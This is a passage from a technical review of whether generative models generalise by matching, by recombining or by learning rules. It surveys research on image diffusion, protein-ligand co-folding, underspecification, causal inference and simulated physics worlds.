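Different parts of a new picture can therefore come from different training pictures. Suppose there are two training pictures, and the program divides each into nine patches. If each patch of a new picture could match either one independently, there would be 2⁹ = 512 possible results, 510 of them new. In practice the patches overlap and must match where they meet, which leaves fewer possibilities but makes the joins look natural. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic, which is a form of what this report earlier called recombination.

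Kamb and Ganguli used this theory to calculate, from the training set and the starting noise, which picture a trained network would produce, without training one. The best version of their calculation explained a median of between 94% and 96% of the variation between pixels on four sets of small pictures. The theory also accounts for a familiar fault of image generators, extra fingers and limbs. A network that uses only a small patch of the picture in the last stages of noise removal cannot detect how many fingers the hand already has.

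For networks with attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of a picture affect each other, the median fell to about 77% on CIFAR. Most large image generators use attention, so patches are probably only part of the explanation for them. Even so, Kamb and Ganguli's results strongly support a version of the matching view, at least for simple image models, which produced new pictures by matching small parts of them to familiar parts.

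### What agreement between two models shows

*Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (Maillard and Goldt, 2026) shows that two models trained on different data can produce the same output, such as the same face, without both having learned the true distribution. The paper analyses a very simple generative model, which estimates how strongly each pair of variables varies together and then draws new samples with the same pattern. In the paper's artificial data, the variance is 1 in every direction except one, where it is 1 + β. That direction represents a hidden factor that organises the data, such as which community each member of a social network belongs to.

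Two such models, trained on separate samples, start to agree when the number of examples, n, is similar to the number of variables, d. The agreement then rises smoothly. But the hidden factor affects only one direction out of d, so it contributes almost nothing to the measured agreement. The models find this factor only when

$$\frac{n}{d}>\frac{1}{\beta^2}$$

and below that threshold their estimates of it have nothing in common. If β is 0.5, for example, the models need more than four examples per variable. At exactly four, the formula for agreement already gives more than 0.9 out of 1, although neither model has found the factor. Models can also find a strong factor before their outputs agree.

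Maillard and Goldt found a similar separation in real diffusion models trained on CelebA, and in the pictures that Kadkhodaie and colleagues had generated. Coarse features such as overall brightness account for most of the variation in real images, and two models agree on those very easily. After the researchers corrected for this, agreement on the hidden structure appeared abruptly as the training set grew. They point out that two models could both miss the same kinds of picture entirely and still agree closely on the rest. They warn that such a model may generate good samples but mislead a scientist who uses it to learn how the data arose.

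The experiment with two sets of faces also provides little evidence about cases unlike the training data, since both sets came from the same collection. If the argument from compression is right, well-trained models should come to agree outside their data as well. Testing that would require comparing the two models on something other than faces. Even then, agreement might reflect a shared inductive bias, because both networks had the same design.

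### Fitting a drug into a protein

Biologists have a measure of novelty that does not depend on a model's success. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on the surface of a protein, and designers want to know how a candidate molecule, called a ligand, will sit there. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs introduced in 2024, predicts this with a diffusion model that generates the positions of the atoms. Its training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that scientists have measured in the laboratory. On PoseBusters, a test with 428 such structures, AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand within 2 ångströms of its measured position about three-quarters of the time. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and the bonds between carbon atoms are about 1.5 ångströms long.)

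New entries in the archive often closely resemble old ones, so a good average score may come mostly from familiar cases. Škrinjar and colleagues (2025), in *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, built a test for this called Runs N' Poses. They collected 2,600 protein-ligand structures released after the models' training cutoff. For each one, they searched the older structures for the closest match, comparing the pocket and how the ligand sat in it. They tested AlphaFold 3 and three models with similar designs (Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix).

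All four models did well when the training data contained a close match, and got worse as the similarity fell. On the least similar structures, they succeeded only in a minority of cases. The researchers concluded that the models largely memorise how ligands sit in their pockets. The models did somewhat better on ligands that appeared in many different training pockets than on those that appeared in only one. This suggests that varied data helps a model separate the ligand from its usual surroundings.

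The decline is what we would expect if the models worked by matching, but it doesn't prove that they do. Unusual structures may be harder for other reasons, such as a more flexible ligand, and a model that had learned some chemistry imperfectly might also do worse on them. The decline is still a serious practical problem, because a new drug often has no close relative in the archive.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tried a more direct test in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*. They started with CDK2, a protein that helps control cell division, and ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. The measured structure of the pair is well known. They then changed the protein's sequence so that the pocket where ATP binds should no longer hold it. In one version they replaced the amino acids around the pocket with glycine,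 the smallest amino acid, which removed most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. In another they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the space.

When researchers altered the binding pocket but left the rest of the protein familiar, AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom mostly still placed ATP in or near the original pocket. In some predictions, atoms overlapped in physically impossible ways. Altering the pocket is an intervention in the sense used earlier. The models apparently matched the protein to familiar examples and placed ATP where it usually binds.

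This experiment has two limitations. Nobody measured the altered proteins in a laboratory, so the expected answer comes from general chemistry. The models also can't predict that a ligand won't bind, so they always place it somewhere, and a model might keep ATP in the old pocket only because no other place was better. The overlapping atoms are stronger evidence that the models haven't learned the physics, because a model that had would avoid them wherever it put the ligand.

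AlphaFold's developers had warned about a related problem in their guidance for the public database of AlphaFold 2 predictions, which says that they have not validated the system for predicting the effects of mutations. Newer models do better on unfamiliar structures. Genesis Molecular AI reported in October 2025 that its model Pearl did about 14% better on Runs N' Poses than the next best model. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced a system that it said more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases.

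If those gains came from better training on the same structures, they would suggest that reliance on close matches is a weakness of particular models rather than a permanent limit. But drug companies hold many structures they have never published. A case unlike anything in the public archive may still resemble examples in a model's private training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model has learned more chemistry or has only seen more examples.

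## The view that the data leave behaviour elsewhere undetermined

A model that gives wrong answers in unfamiliar cases may still have generalised well. It may have learned one of several coherent rules that apply everywhere and fit the training data. For example, a model that had learned the capped rule for the rolling ball would make consistent predictions at any speed. On this third view, better learning doesn't solve the problem, because the data don't determine which rule a model should learn.

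### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training method underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data from the same source. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, in which each infected person initially infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so early case counts determine only that difference. In this model, infections initially grow at a rate of 0.1 both for an illness with β = 0.2 and D = 10 and for one with β = 1.1 and D = 1, but the first peaks with about 15% of the population infected at once and the second with about 0.4%. The forecast by D'Amour and colleagues depended on the values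 of β and D from which the computer began its search, even though they had generated their data from the same equations they were fitting.

They also trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. If the training photographs had simply led the copies to learn the same wrong pattern, they should all have failed in much the same way.

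Small language models can differ even more. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 of them on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two cities. The cities appeared only as codes, so each model had to infer the map from the statements. The models differed only in their random seeds, and their final losses were within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then trained each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using sets of cities that were all in the Americas or all outside them. On questions that mixed the two regions, the models' best accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Models with lower loss tended to do somewhat better, but only two of the 27 with the lowest loss were among the 15 most accurate.

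Most of these models did badly on the mixed questions, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether models adopt different coherent rules. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a clearer case in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. They showed language models three addition and subtraction problems whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, then asked for 68 − 60. A model that continues the sequence answers 4, and a model that does the arithmetic answers 8. They gave questions like this to versions of Olmo 3 saved at different points in its training. One of the models was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Over the same period, its training loss and its scores on ordinary tests looked stable. Larger models did the arithmetic more often, but they switched back and forth in the same way on harder tasks.

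### Different computation inside

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that models with equal scores can behave differently on new kinds of input because they compute their answers differently. They conclude that ordinary testing cannot provide enough assurance that a widely used AI system is safe.

Yang and Park's experiment supports this explanation. They trained two poor models to imitate one of their best. The poor models' accuracy on the mixed questions stayed at about 7% when they learned to copy the good model's outputs, but rose to 28% and 27% when they learned to copy its internal activity. The good model's advantage therefore came from how it represented the cities, which could barely be seen in its outputs on ordinary text.

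Training can even favour a rule that fits the data slightly worse. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw on a result about Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of a network's weights. For a group of settings that implement one solution, the negative logarithm of their total weight is approximately

$$n\ell+\lambda\log n$$

where n is the number of training examples, ℓ is the solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. The solution with the smaller total is more probable. Suppose the intended rule has a loss 0.001 nats lower than a simpler rule, but a complexity 10 units higher. The simpler rule remains more probable until 0.001n exceeds 10 log n, which takes about 117,000 examples. Ordinary training does not carry out Bayesian inference, so the formula is only a rough guide to what real networks do. But it shows how the preference for simplicity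 that helps in Sutskever's argument could also select the wrong rule.

### What hospital records leave open

With enough examples, the formula favours the rule that fits better, but some questions remain open even with unlimited data and a perfect fit. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill and half mildly ill, but nobody records which. The doctors can tell, and mostly treat the severe cases.

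| Patients | Share the doctors treat | Recover with treatment | Recover without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Mild | 20% | 90% | 80% |

Out of 100 patients, the doctors treat 40 with severe illness and 10 with mild illness, and 20 + 9 = 29 of these 50 recover, or 58%. The untreated patients are 10 severe and 40 mild cases, and 3 + 32 = 35 of them recover, or 70%. A generative model that had learned the records perfectly would reproduce these two percentages, which make the treatment look harmful. But if the hospital treated everyone, 25 + 45 = 70 of the 100 patients would recover, and if it treated no one, only 15 + 40 = 55 would.

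Both of the model's percentages are correct for the patients in the records. They mislead only as an answer to a different question, about an intervention. Writing s for severity and do(treated) for a decision to treat everyone, the two quantities are

$$P(\text{recovery}\mid\text{treated})=\sum_s P(\text{recovery}\mid\text{treated},s)\,P(s\mid\text{treated})$$

$$P(\text{recovery}\mid do(\text{treated}))=\sum_s P(\text{recovery}\mid\text{treated},s)\,P(s)$$

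The upper formula gives severe cases a weight of 80%, their share of the treated patients, while the lower one gives them 50%, their share of all patients. Half the patients in the records received the treatment, so the problem isn't a shortage of examples.

A more capable model could not find the right answer in these records either, because hospitals where the treatment has different effects could produce the same records. At one hospital, doctors decide whom to treat by coin toss, and the treatment harms patients. At another, the treatment has no effect, but a hidden factor influences both who is treated and who recovers.

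| Effect of the treatment | Recovery in the records, treated / untreated | Recovery if everyone is treated | Recovery if no one is treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helps, and doctors favour severe cases | 58% / 70% | 70% | 55% |
| It harms, and doctors toss a coin | 58% / 70% | 58% | 70% |
| It does nothing, and a hidden factor affects both | 58% / 70% | 64% | 64% |

Without further assumptions, the records show only that treating everyone would give a recovery rate between 29% and 79%. Of 100 patients, 29 recovered with treatment, and anywhere from none to all of the 50 untreated patients might have recovered with it. More records of the same kind would not narrow this range. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) examines a related limit on how well real health records can separate patients' physiology from the way hospitals care for them.

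### What the theorems about causes show

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove a general version of this result. They distinguish three kinds of question, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- **Observation:** how likely is recovery for a patient who received the treatment?
- **Intervention:** how likely would recovery be if we gave the treatment?
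- **Counterfactual:** would this patient, who died untreated, have survived with the treatment?

Their causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost any system of causes, complete answers to one kind of question do not determine all the answers to the next kind. "Almost any" means that a system drawn at random from a smooth distribution over all possible systems has zero probability of being an exception. Between observation and intervention, there are no exceptions. The proof resembles the last row of the table. Given any system in which some variables depend on others, one can build another where a single hidden factor sets every variable. The two systems produce identical observations, but in the new one, changing one variable never affects the rest.

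A model can still guess right under the theorem, but the right answer has to come from something besides the observations, such as knowledge of which variables affect which. If the hospital recorded severity, and we knew that nothing else affected both treatment and recovery, the lower formula would give the correct 70%. A model's inductive bias might also happen to favour the true causes.

Compression may not supply such a bias, even though a description of the true causes is often short. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs systems of n variables where a description of fixed length is enough to answer every question about observations, while answering questions about interventions takes a number of bits that grows with n². Compressing the observations would not require a model to learn those extra bits. These are worst cases, and the gap may be smaller in real systems.

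*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes good decisions after any of a wide range of known changes to that environment, without further training. The closer its decisions are to optimal, the more accurate the model must be. This theorem may seem to counter the view that the data leave behaviour elsewhere undetermined.

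The proof shows how to recover the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent bets at even odds on whether a patient will recover. It knows that with probability q the hospital treats everyone, and that otherwise nobody recovers. If treating everyone leads to a recovery rate of r, this patient's chance of recovery is qr, so the agent should bet on recovery only when q is above 1/(2r). An observer who saw the bets change at q = 0.71 could work out that r is 70%. If they changed at 0.86, r would be 58%. From enough bets of this kind, the observer could work out the whole causal model.

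The theorem shows that an agent that copes with all these changes has learned the causes. It doesn't show that training on a large body of data will produce such an agent, and Richens and Everitt point out that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. The three hospitals in the table have identical records, but the best bet differs among them, so no method that uses only those records can guarantee good bets at all three.

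The theorem also makes the demanding assumption that the agent can cope with changes to every variable in its environment. Good performance on a narrower set of tasks is weaker evidence of causal knowledge. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent concerned only with immediate results can act optimally without learning what its actions lead to.

### When a model's own output becomes evidence

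A language model itself intervenes on a document whenever it adds text. The words in its training data came from people who may have known things the text doesn't mention. Nobody with such knowledge chose the words the model generates, but the model predicts each next word as if somebody had chosen the previous ones that way.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the error with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from recordings of the expert that do not show how the expert knew. When asked to play, the model picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because the opened box contained the prize in every recording. The correct probability is one half, because a random choice gives no information about where the prize is.

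The error can persist even when the model is given the results of its choices. In another example, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model of the expert's play starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best. If it picks a machine and wins nothing, that machine's chance should fall to about 8%. But a model that treats its own pick as the expert's first raises the chance to 60%, and the loss brings it down only to 33%, which is still higher than the original 20%. Ortega and colleagues ran this simulation three times, and in one run the model played the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds. They then changed the model so that it learned only from the payouts and not from its own picks. In all three runs of this version, it was mostly playing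 the best machine by the end.

A language model could make the same mistake while writing a report on a policy that nobody has tried. If it happens to write that the policy succeeded, it may continue with the details of a success, because people who wrote such sentences in the training data usually knew the outcome. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the prompt makes clear what the writer knows, and potentially large when the prompt is ambiguous and the model can't get more information. Proposals to question a predictor about hypothetical worlds are especially vulnerable to this mistake.

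Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training and then showing it what the expert would have done in its place. Recordings alone can't provide this, because they show only what followed the expert's own choices. Developers now often train language models further on text the models generated, which may reduce the error.

### Learning more than the examples show

Developers often adapt a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. The model may then change in ways the examples don't show. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning models to give birds their nineteenth-century names. Terry (2026) recounts in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* that the models then generally behaved as if they came from the nineteenth century.

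The examples fit at least two rules, "use old names for birds" and "answer as someone from the nineteenth century would", and questions about birds alone can't distinguish between them. Following the broader rule takes considerable knowledge of the period, so the result is hard to explain as a failure to generalise. The models generalised coherently, but more broadly than the examples required.

People can explain this result after seeing it, but such effects are harder to predict. Terry fine-tuned one copy of a language model on 99 examples of naming a team from the American South as its favourite, and another on 98 examples with teams from coastal states. Terry predicted that the Southern copy would become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal, then asked both nine political questions. Both copies' answers changed, but in similar ways and with no clear political direction.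 For example, the original model rated its support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 5 out of 9, while both copies often gave 0. Terry suggests that the examples may only have taught the models to express opinions, or made them less coherent. Some of the copies' explanations were nonsense, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the bird-name result for the view that models adopt a different coherent rule.

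Similar problems occur in commercial products. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13. It replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. They argue that training examples show a behaviour, such as correcting people's mistakes, but rarely show exactly when it is appropriate. A model can then learn to link the behaviour to an irrelevant feature, such as a question's phrasing. They traced similar errors in another model, Tülu 3, to patterns in its published training data. Claude's data are not public, so the cause of its error is less certain.

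### Data that include experiments

The hospital example gives the model only one kind of record, whereas the internet also contains reports of clinical trials, engineering tests and many everyday attempts to change something. In a randomised trial at the hospital, about half of the patients in each group would have been severe cases. The trial would have found recovery rates of about 70% with treatment and 55% without, which only the first row of the table predicts. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because a trial's results are information about an intervention. A language model can learn those results by predicting the text of the trial report.

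Even a little information of another kind can eliminate many of the possible rules. In the epidemic example, doctors could find out whether patients stay infectious for one day or ten by monitoring a few of them. D'Amour and colleagues note that epidemiologists use such measurements, along with data on how often people meet. Richens and Everitt add that training an agent to do well in many different environments encourages it to learn the causes, since it can't do well in all of them otherwise.

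This is a good reply to the claim that training on text can never teach a model about causes, but it is weaker for interventions that nobody has tried. A trial shows how a treatment affects patients like those in the trial, and applying the result to a new treatment or a very different group requires assuming that the same causes operate there. A model trained on the trial report might still rely on the hospital's records if such records are much more common in its training data.

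The second and third views suggest different remedies. If a model mainly matches new cases to familiar ones, it needs training data close to the cases it will face. If the data fit several rules, a few well-chosen experiments could be more useful than another million examples of the usual kind. Researchers can compare these remedies in simulated worlds, where they know the true rule and can choose which interventions a model sees.

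## Do models recover a known rule? Tests in simulated worlds

Researchers have run an experiment very like the one with the rolling ball. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained diffusion models on videos from a two-dimensional simulator, then tested them on balls with speeds and sizes that never occurred in training. The videos showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball falling under gravity after a sideways throw. For each kind of motion, the researchers used 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos and models with 22.5 million, 89.5 million or 310 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They trained these models from scratch, so no other footage could have taught them about motion. (A separate component that compresses the frames had learned from ordinary pictures and video.)

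Each model received the first three frames of a video, which are enough to show how fast the ball is moving, and generated the rest. A program then located each ball from its coloured pixels and calculated its velocity from the change in position between frames. The error is the average difference between this velocity, $\hat v$, and the true one, $v$, over the N balls and the set T of frames in which they are fully visible:

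$$e=\frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t\in T}\left|v_t^i-\hat v_t^i\right|$$

For constant motion, even the simulator's own videos have a speed error of 0.010, because measuring from pixels is slightly imprecise. The 310-million-parameter model, trained on 3 million videos, had an error of 0.012 inside the training range and 0.427 outside it. The larger error is about a tenth of the top training speed, which was 4 in the simulator's units.

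Neither more training data nor a larger model consistently reduced errors outside the training range. The 89.5-million-parameter model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as its training set grew from 30,000 to 3 million videos, and a 456-million-parameter model did no better. Errors for falling and colliding balls were also roughly ten times larger outside the range than inside it.

### The ball that turned round

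The models' mistakes tended to resemble their training videos. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a model only on videos of slow balls (speeds of 1 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4). When the opening frames showed a ball at a medium speed, the model tended to make it slow down or speed up. When the gap in the training speeds was narrower, the model predicted most of the missing speeds correctly.

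For collisions, Kang and colleagues left some combinations of the two balls' starting velocities out of the training data. Errors were small for missing combinations inside the convex hull of the training ones and large for those outside it. Balestriero and colleagues had found that the hull was a poor predictor of how well networks classify pictures. It predicted errors well here, probably because Kang and colleagues computed it from the two velocities that determine the outcome rather than from thousands of pixels.

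Kang and colleagues trained a model on videos of balls moving at speeds of 2.5 to 4, then tested it on slower balls. When all the training balls moved right, the model made the slow balls go too fast. When the researchers added mirror images of the training videos, a slow ball moving right would sometimes turn round and move left, which breaks the law of inertia. They suggest that the model had taken a leftward video as its closest match. The mirrored videos also put the slow balls in a gap between leftward and rightward speeds of 2.5, and in the earlier gap experiment, balls had also drifted toward speeds on either side of the gap.

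The researchers compared attributes in pairs to find out which ones make a training video count as a close match. They trained one model only on red balls and blue squares, then showed it blue balls and red squares. In all 1,400 tests, the model kept the colour and changed the shape, so a blue ball became a blue square. Across all the pairings, colour mattered most, followed by size, velocity and shape.

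This is strong evidence that these models match new cases to familiar ones, but the training data may also have been too limited to show which rule was correct. Every blue object in training was a square, so "blue objects are square" fitted the videos as well as "objects keep their shape". A person would choose the second rule because they have watched objects keep their shape all their life, but these models lacked that experience.

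### New combinations of familiar objects

Scale helped much more with recombination. Kang and colleagues used a second simulator, in which objects such as bars, jars and balls fall and hit each other. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which allows 70 combinations. They reserved ten combinations for testing and trained models on up to 60 others, with 100,000 videos of each. People then judged which generated videos broke the laws of physics.

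| Combinations in training | Training videos | Implausible, familiar combinations | Implausible, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

These results are for the 456-million-parameter model. When trained on 60 combinations, the 89.5-million-parameter model produced implausible videos of new combinations 24% of the time, so model size mattered as well.

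The set of six combinations already included every pair of object types, so seeing each pair together was not enough. The number of videos grew tenfold along with the number of combinations, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects. Variety probably mattered more, because all the models trained for the same number of steps and did about equally well on familiar combinations. Training a model on 6 million videos of only six combinations would have shown which mattered more.

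### Building in part of the rule

In August 2026, Li, Liu and colleagues applied the first kind of test to a different kind of model in *Learning How the World Evolves*. Their network reduces each frame to a set of positions and sizes, measures how these change over the first three frames, and then extends the motion one step at a time. The arithmetic that turns acceleration into speed and speed into position is fixed, so the network learns only how the acceleration changes. They trained it on speeds of 1 to 4 and tested it on speeds as low as 0.05 and as high as 6.

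They trained one copy of their network on five kinds of motion at once, and its average error in position rose from 0.050 inside the training range to 0.068 outside it. The error of a diffusion model like those of Kang and colleagues, with 26 times as many parameters, rose from 0.086 to 0.592. When the researchers removed the built-in arithmetic from their network, its error was 0.494 even inside the training range.

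For a ball at constant speed, though, the built-in arithmetic is the right rule. Adding the same distance at every step works at any speed, so the network only has to learn to keep the acceleration at zero. Collisions are a harder test because the fixed arithmetic doesn't cover them. The network's error after impact nearly doubled outside the training range, from 0.060 to 0.112. The experiment used simple objects and one training run per model. It is good evidence that a suitable inductive bias makes extrapolation possible, but the researchers supplied much of the rule themselves.

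### Taxi routes without a map

Good predictions inside the training range don't show that a model has learned the rule either. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the usual design for language models, on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each example listed a starting point, a destination and the turns between them, such as "north, east, east". The models never saw a map. A model trained on the shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

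To test whether such a model has learned the map, we can check whether its next turn is always possible. The models passed this test almost perfectly, but it is a weak one. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

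They therefore designed two stricter tests. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a model with a consistent map should allow the same continuations after both. The model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1 on this test, and one trained on random routes scored 0.50. If two routes lead to different places, the model should allow some continuations after one route but not the other. The shortest-route model found 20% of these continuations, while the random-route model found nearly all of them.

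The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the random-route model's directions. This map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. As a check, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors could not explain the flaws in the model's map.

They then forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with other legal ones. This is an intervention, because the turn no longer comes from a driver following the best route. Without detours, 99% of the shortest-route model's journeys were valid. When each turn had a 1% chance of being a detour, the figure was 69%, and at 10% it was 8%. The random-route model still completed 97% of its journeys when half the turns were detours. Its training data contained many recoveries from wrong turns, while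 the shortest-route model's data contained none, because drivers on the shortest route never have to recover from one. This broader data made the random-route model reliable on detours even though it lacked a consistent map.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Someone who knows Newton's law of gravitation can predict a planet's path and calculate the force on it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model trained to predict paths could also apply the law to calculate forces. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

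In what they call an inductive bias probe, they fine-tune the model on a small amount of data from a new task and look at how it fills in the rest. In Newton's physics, the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine everything about an orbit. A model that relied on these quantities should give similar answers for two orbits with similar values. This model often didn't, and it sometimes gave similar answers for orbits with very different values.

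The researchers next fine-tuned the model to predict forces. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve distance. The researchers also tested a very simple method that predicts from the two most similar examples. When they gave this method the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found the correct law from its predictions every time. So even a method that only matches cases can recover the law if it compares them on the right quantities.

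A planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so no model could infer the mass from the path, which arguably made the test unfair. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, which left only the distance to vary. The odd formulas may still describe noise in the predictions more than any law inside the network, but either way, the model did not apply Newton's law to the new task.

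Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. The model therefore started training with no information about which intervals were neighbours, and even after 20 billion tokens it had only a rough internal map of space. Liu and colleagues instead used plain numbers for the coordinates, and added noise to the earlier positions during training so that the network became less sensitive to its own errors.

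What this network learned depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100, linear probes (simple formulas applied to the network's internal activity) could recover the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost exactly. With only two, they could recover the force instead. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force, and both descriptions fit the data. The network with 100 positions also predicted more accurately, so lower error was not a sign that a network had learned Newton's deeper law.

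The force result is less surprising than it sounds. For short time steps of length Δt, a planet with acceleration a moves according to

$$x_{t+1}\approx 2x_t-x_{t-1}+a\,(\Delta t)^2$$

A network that accurately predicts a planet's next position from its last two must calculate the acceleration in some form, and the force is that acceleration times the planet's mass. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force network would do better on orbits unlike any in training, but they didn't test this.

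### The board inside Othello-GPT

Some networks have learned to represent things that their training data doesn't show directly. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a board and turning over their opponent's. In 2023, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained transformers, known as Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from a list of the moves so far. The lists named only squares and never showed the board, yet probes could recover the state of the board from the networks' internal activity. This suggests that the networks had learned to track the position by learning to predict moves.

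Vafa and colleagues applied their stricter tests to two of these networks in their 2024 study. The one trained on computer-generated games did well. It mostly treated different openings that reach the same board as equivalent, and produced near-perfect games even when the researchers replaced some of its moves. The one trained on championship games failed both kinds of test. Skilled players avoid most possible positions, much as drivers on the shortest route avoid most wrong turns.

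In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained their own Othello models and then fine-tuned them to reproduce the board. The models often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the true one. They had apparently recovered as much of the board as their training task required. This still helped with another task. After fine-tuning to predict which player had more discs, a transformer first trained on Othello games was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without that earlier training.

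### Physical equations from unfamiliar starting points

Stronger evidence of success off-distribution comes from Nguyen and Sandfeld (2026), in *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics*. They simulated several physical processes, including fluid flow, chemical reactions and the movement of defects in crystals. In each, an equation determines how fast conditions change at every point. Each network learned one process from only 100 simulations and then predicted 100 steps ahead. (The networks give a single prediction instead of a distribution, so they aren't strictly generative models, but they face the same problem.)

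For two of the processes, the researchers tested the networks on starting states very different from those in training. The crystal simulations used for training were so crowded with loop-shaped defects that no single loop was visible, while the test pictures contained just a few loops or lines. The chemical simulations started from random disturbances in training and from neat lines or blobs in the test. A network called me-UNet did well on both processes. On the chemical process, its typical error was about 0.04 from the new starting states and 0.03 from familiar ones, on values scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A standard vision transformer's errors were 67 and 206, so its predictions had gone far outside that range.

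The comparison with transformers is weaker than it appears from those numbers. The same transformer had an error of 9 even on familiar chemical simulations, so it had never learned the process. In the crystal tests, most of the networks captured the main behaviour.

me-UNet differed from the other models in how closely its design matched the equations. It is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every point of the picture. The equations also apply one rule everywhere, under which the change at a point depends on its immediate surroundings. The simulated area also wraps round, so anything leaving on the right comes back on the left, and me-UNet's filters wrap round in the same way. Another convolutional network in the study also did well on the new starting states.

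Nguyen and Sandfeld think that me-UNet learned the underlying dynamics instead of memorising typical pictures. But the test pictures may have been new as a whole yet made of small patches much like those in training. In that case, me-UNet would have succeeded through a kind of recombination, similar to the patch mosaics that Kamb and Ganguli found in image generators. The tests changed only the starting states, not the equations or their constants. Testing the model on local conditions outside the training range, such as much steeper changes in concentration, could help distinguish the two explanations.

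### Do small models tell us about large ones?

Most of these networks learned from a single narrow world. A large model trained on many kinds of video has far more evidence that objects keep their shape and that moving things keep moving, and it might apply this to a ball moving faster than any in a small training set. The closest test so far is *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers fine-tuned six large pretrained video models on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling shaken by an earthquake. Before fine-tuning, none of the six could produce a normal swing. For comparison, the researchers also trained two models from scratch on the same videos.

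On familiar cases, the models trained from scratch had about half the error of Wan, the most accurate pretrained model, but they did much worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers tested lamps that hung lower or higher than any in training and calculated the pendulum length that would produce each generated swing. For Wan, that length was outside the training range, on the correct side, in all 36 tests, compared with only 14 to 18 for the models trained from scratch. When three objects hung from the ceiling instead of one, the models trained from scratch merged them into a single object in the centre, while all six pretrained models kept them separate.

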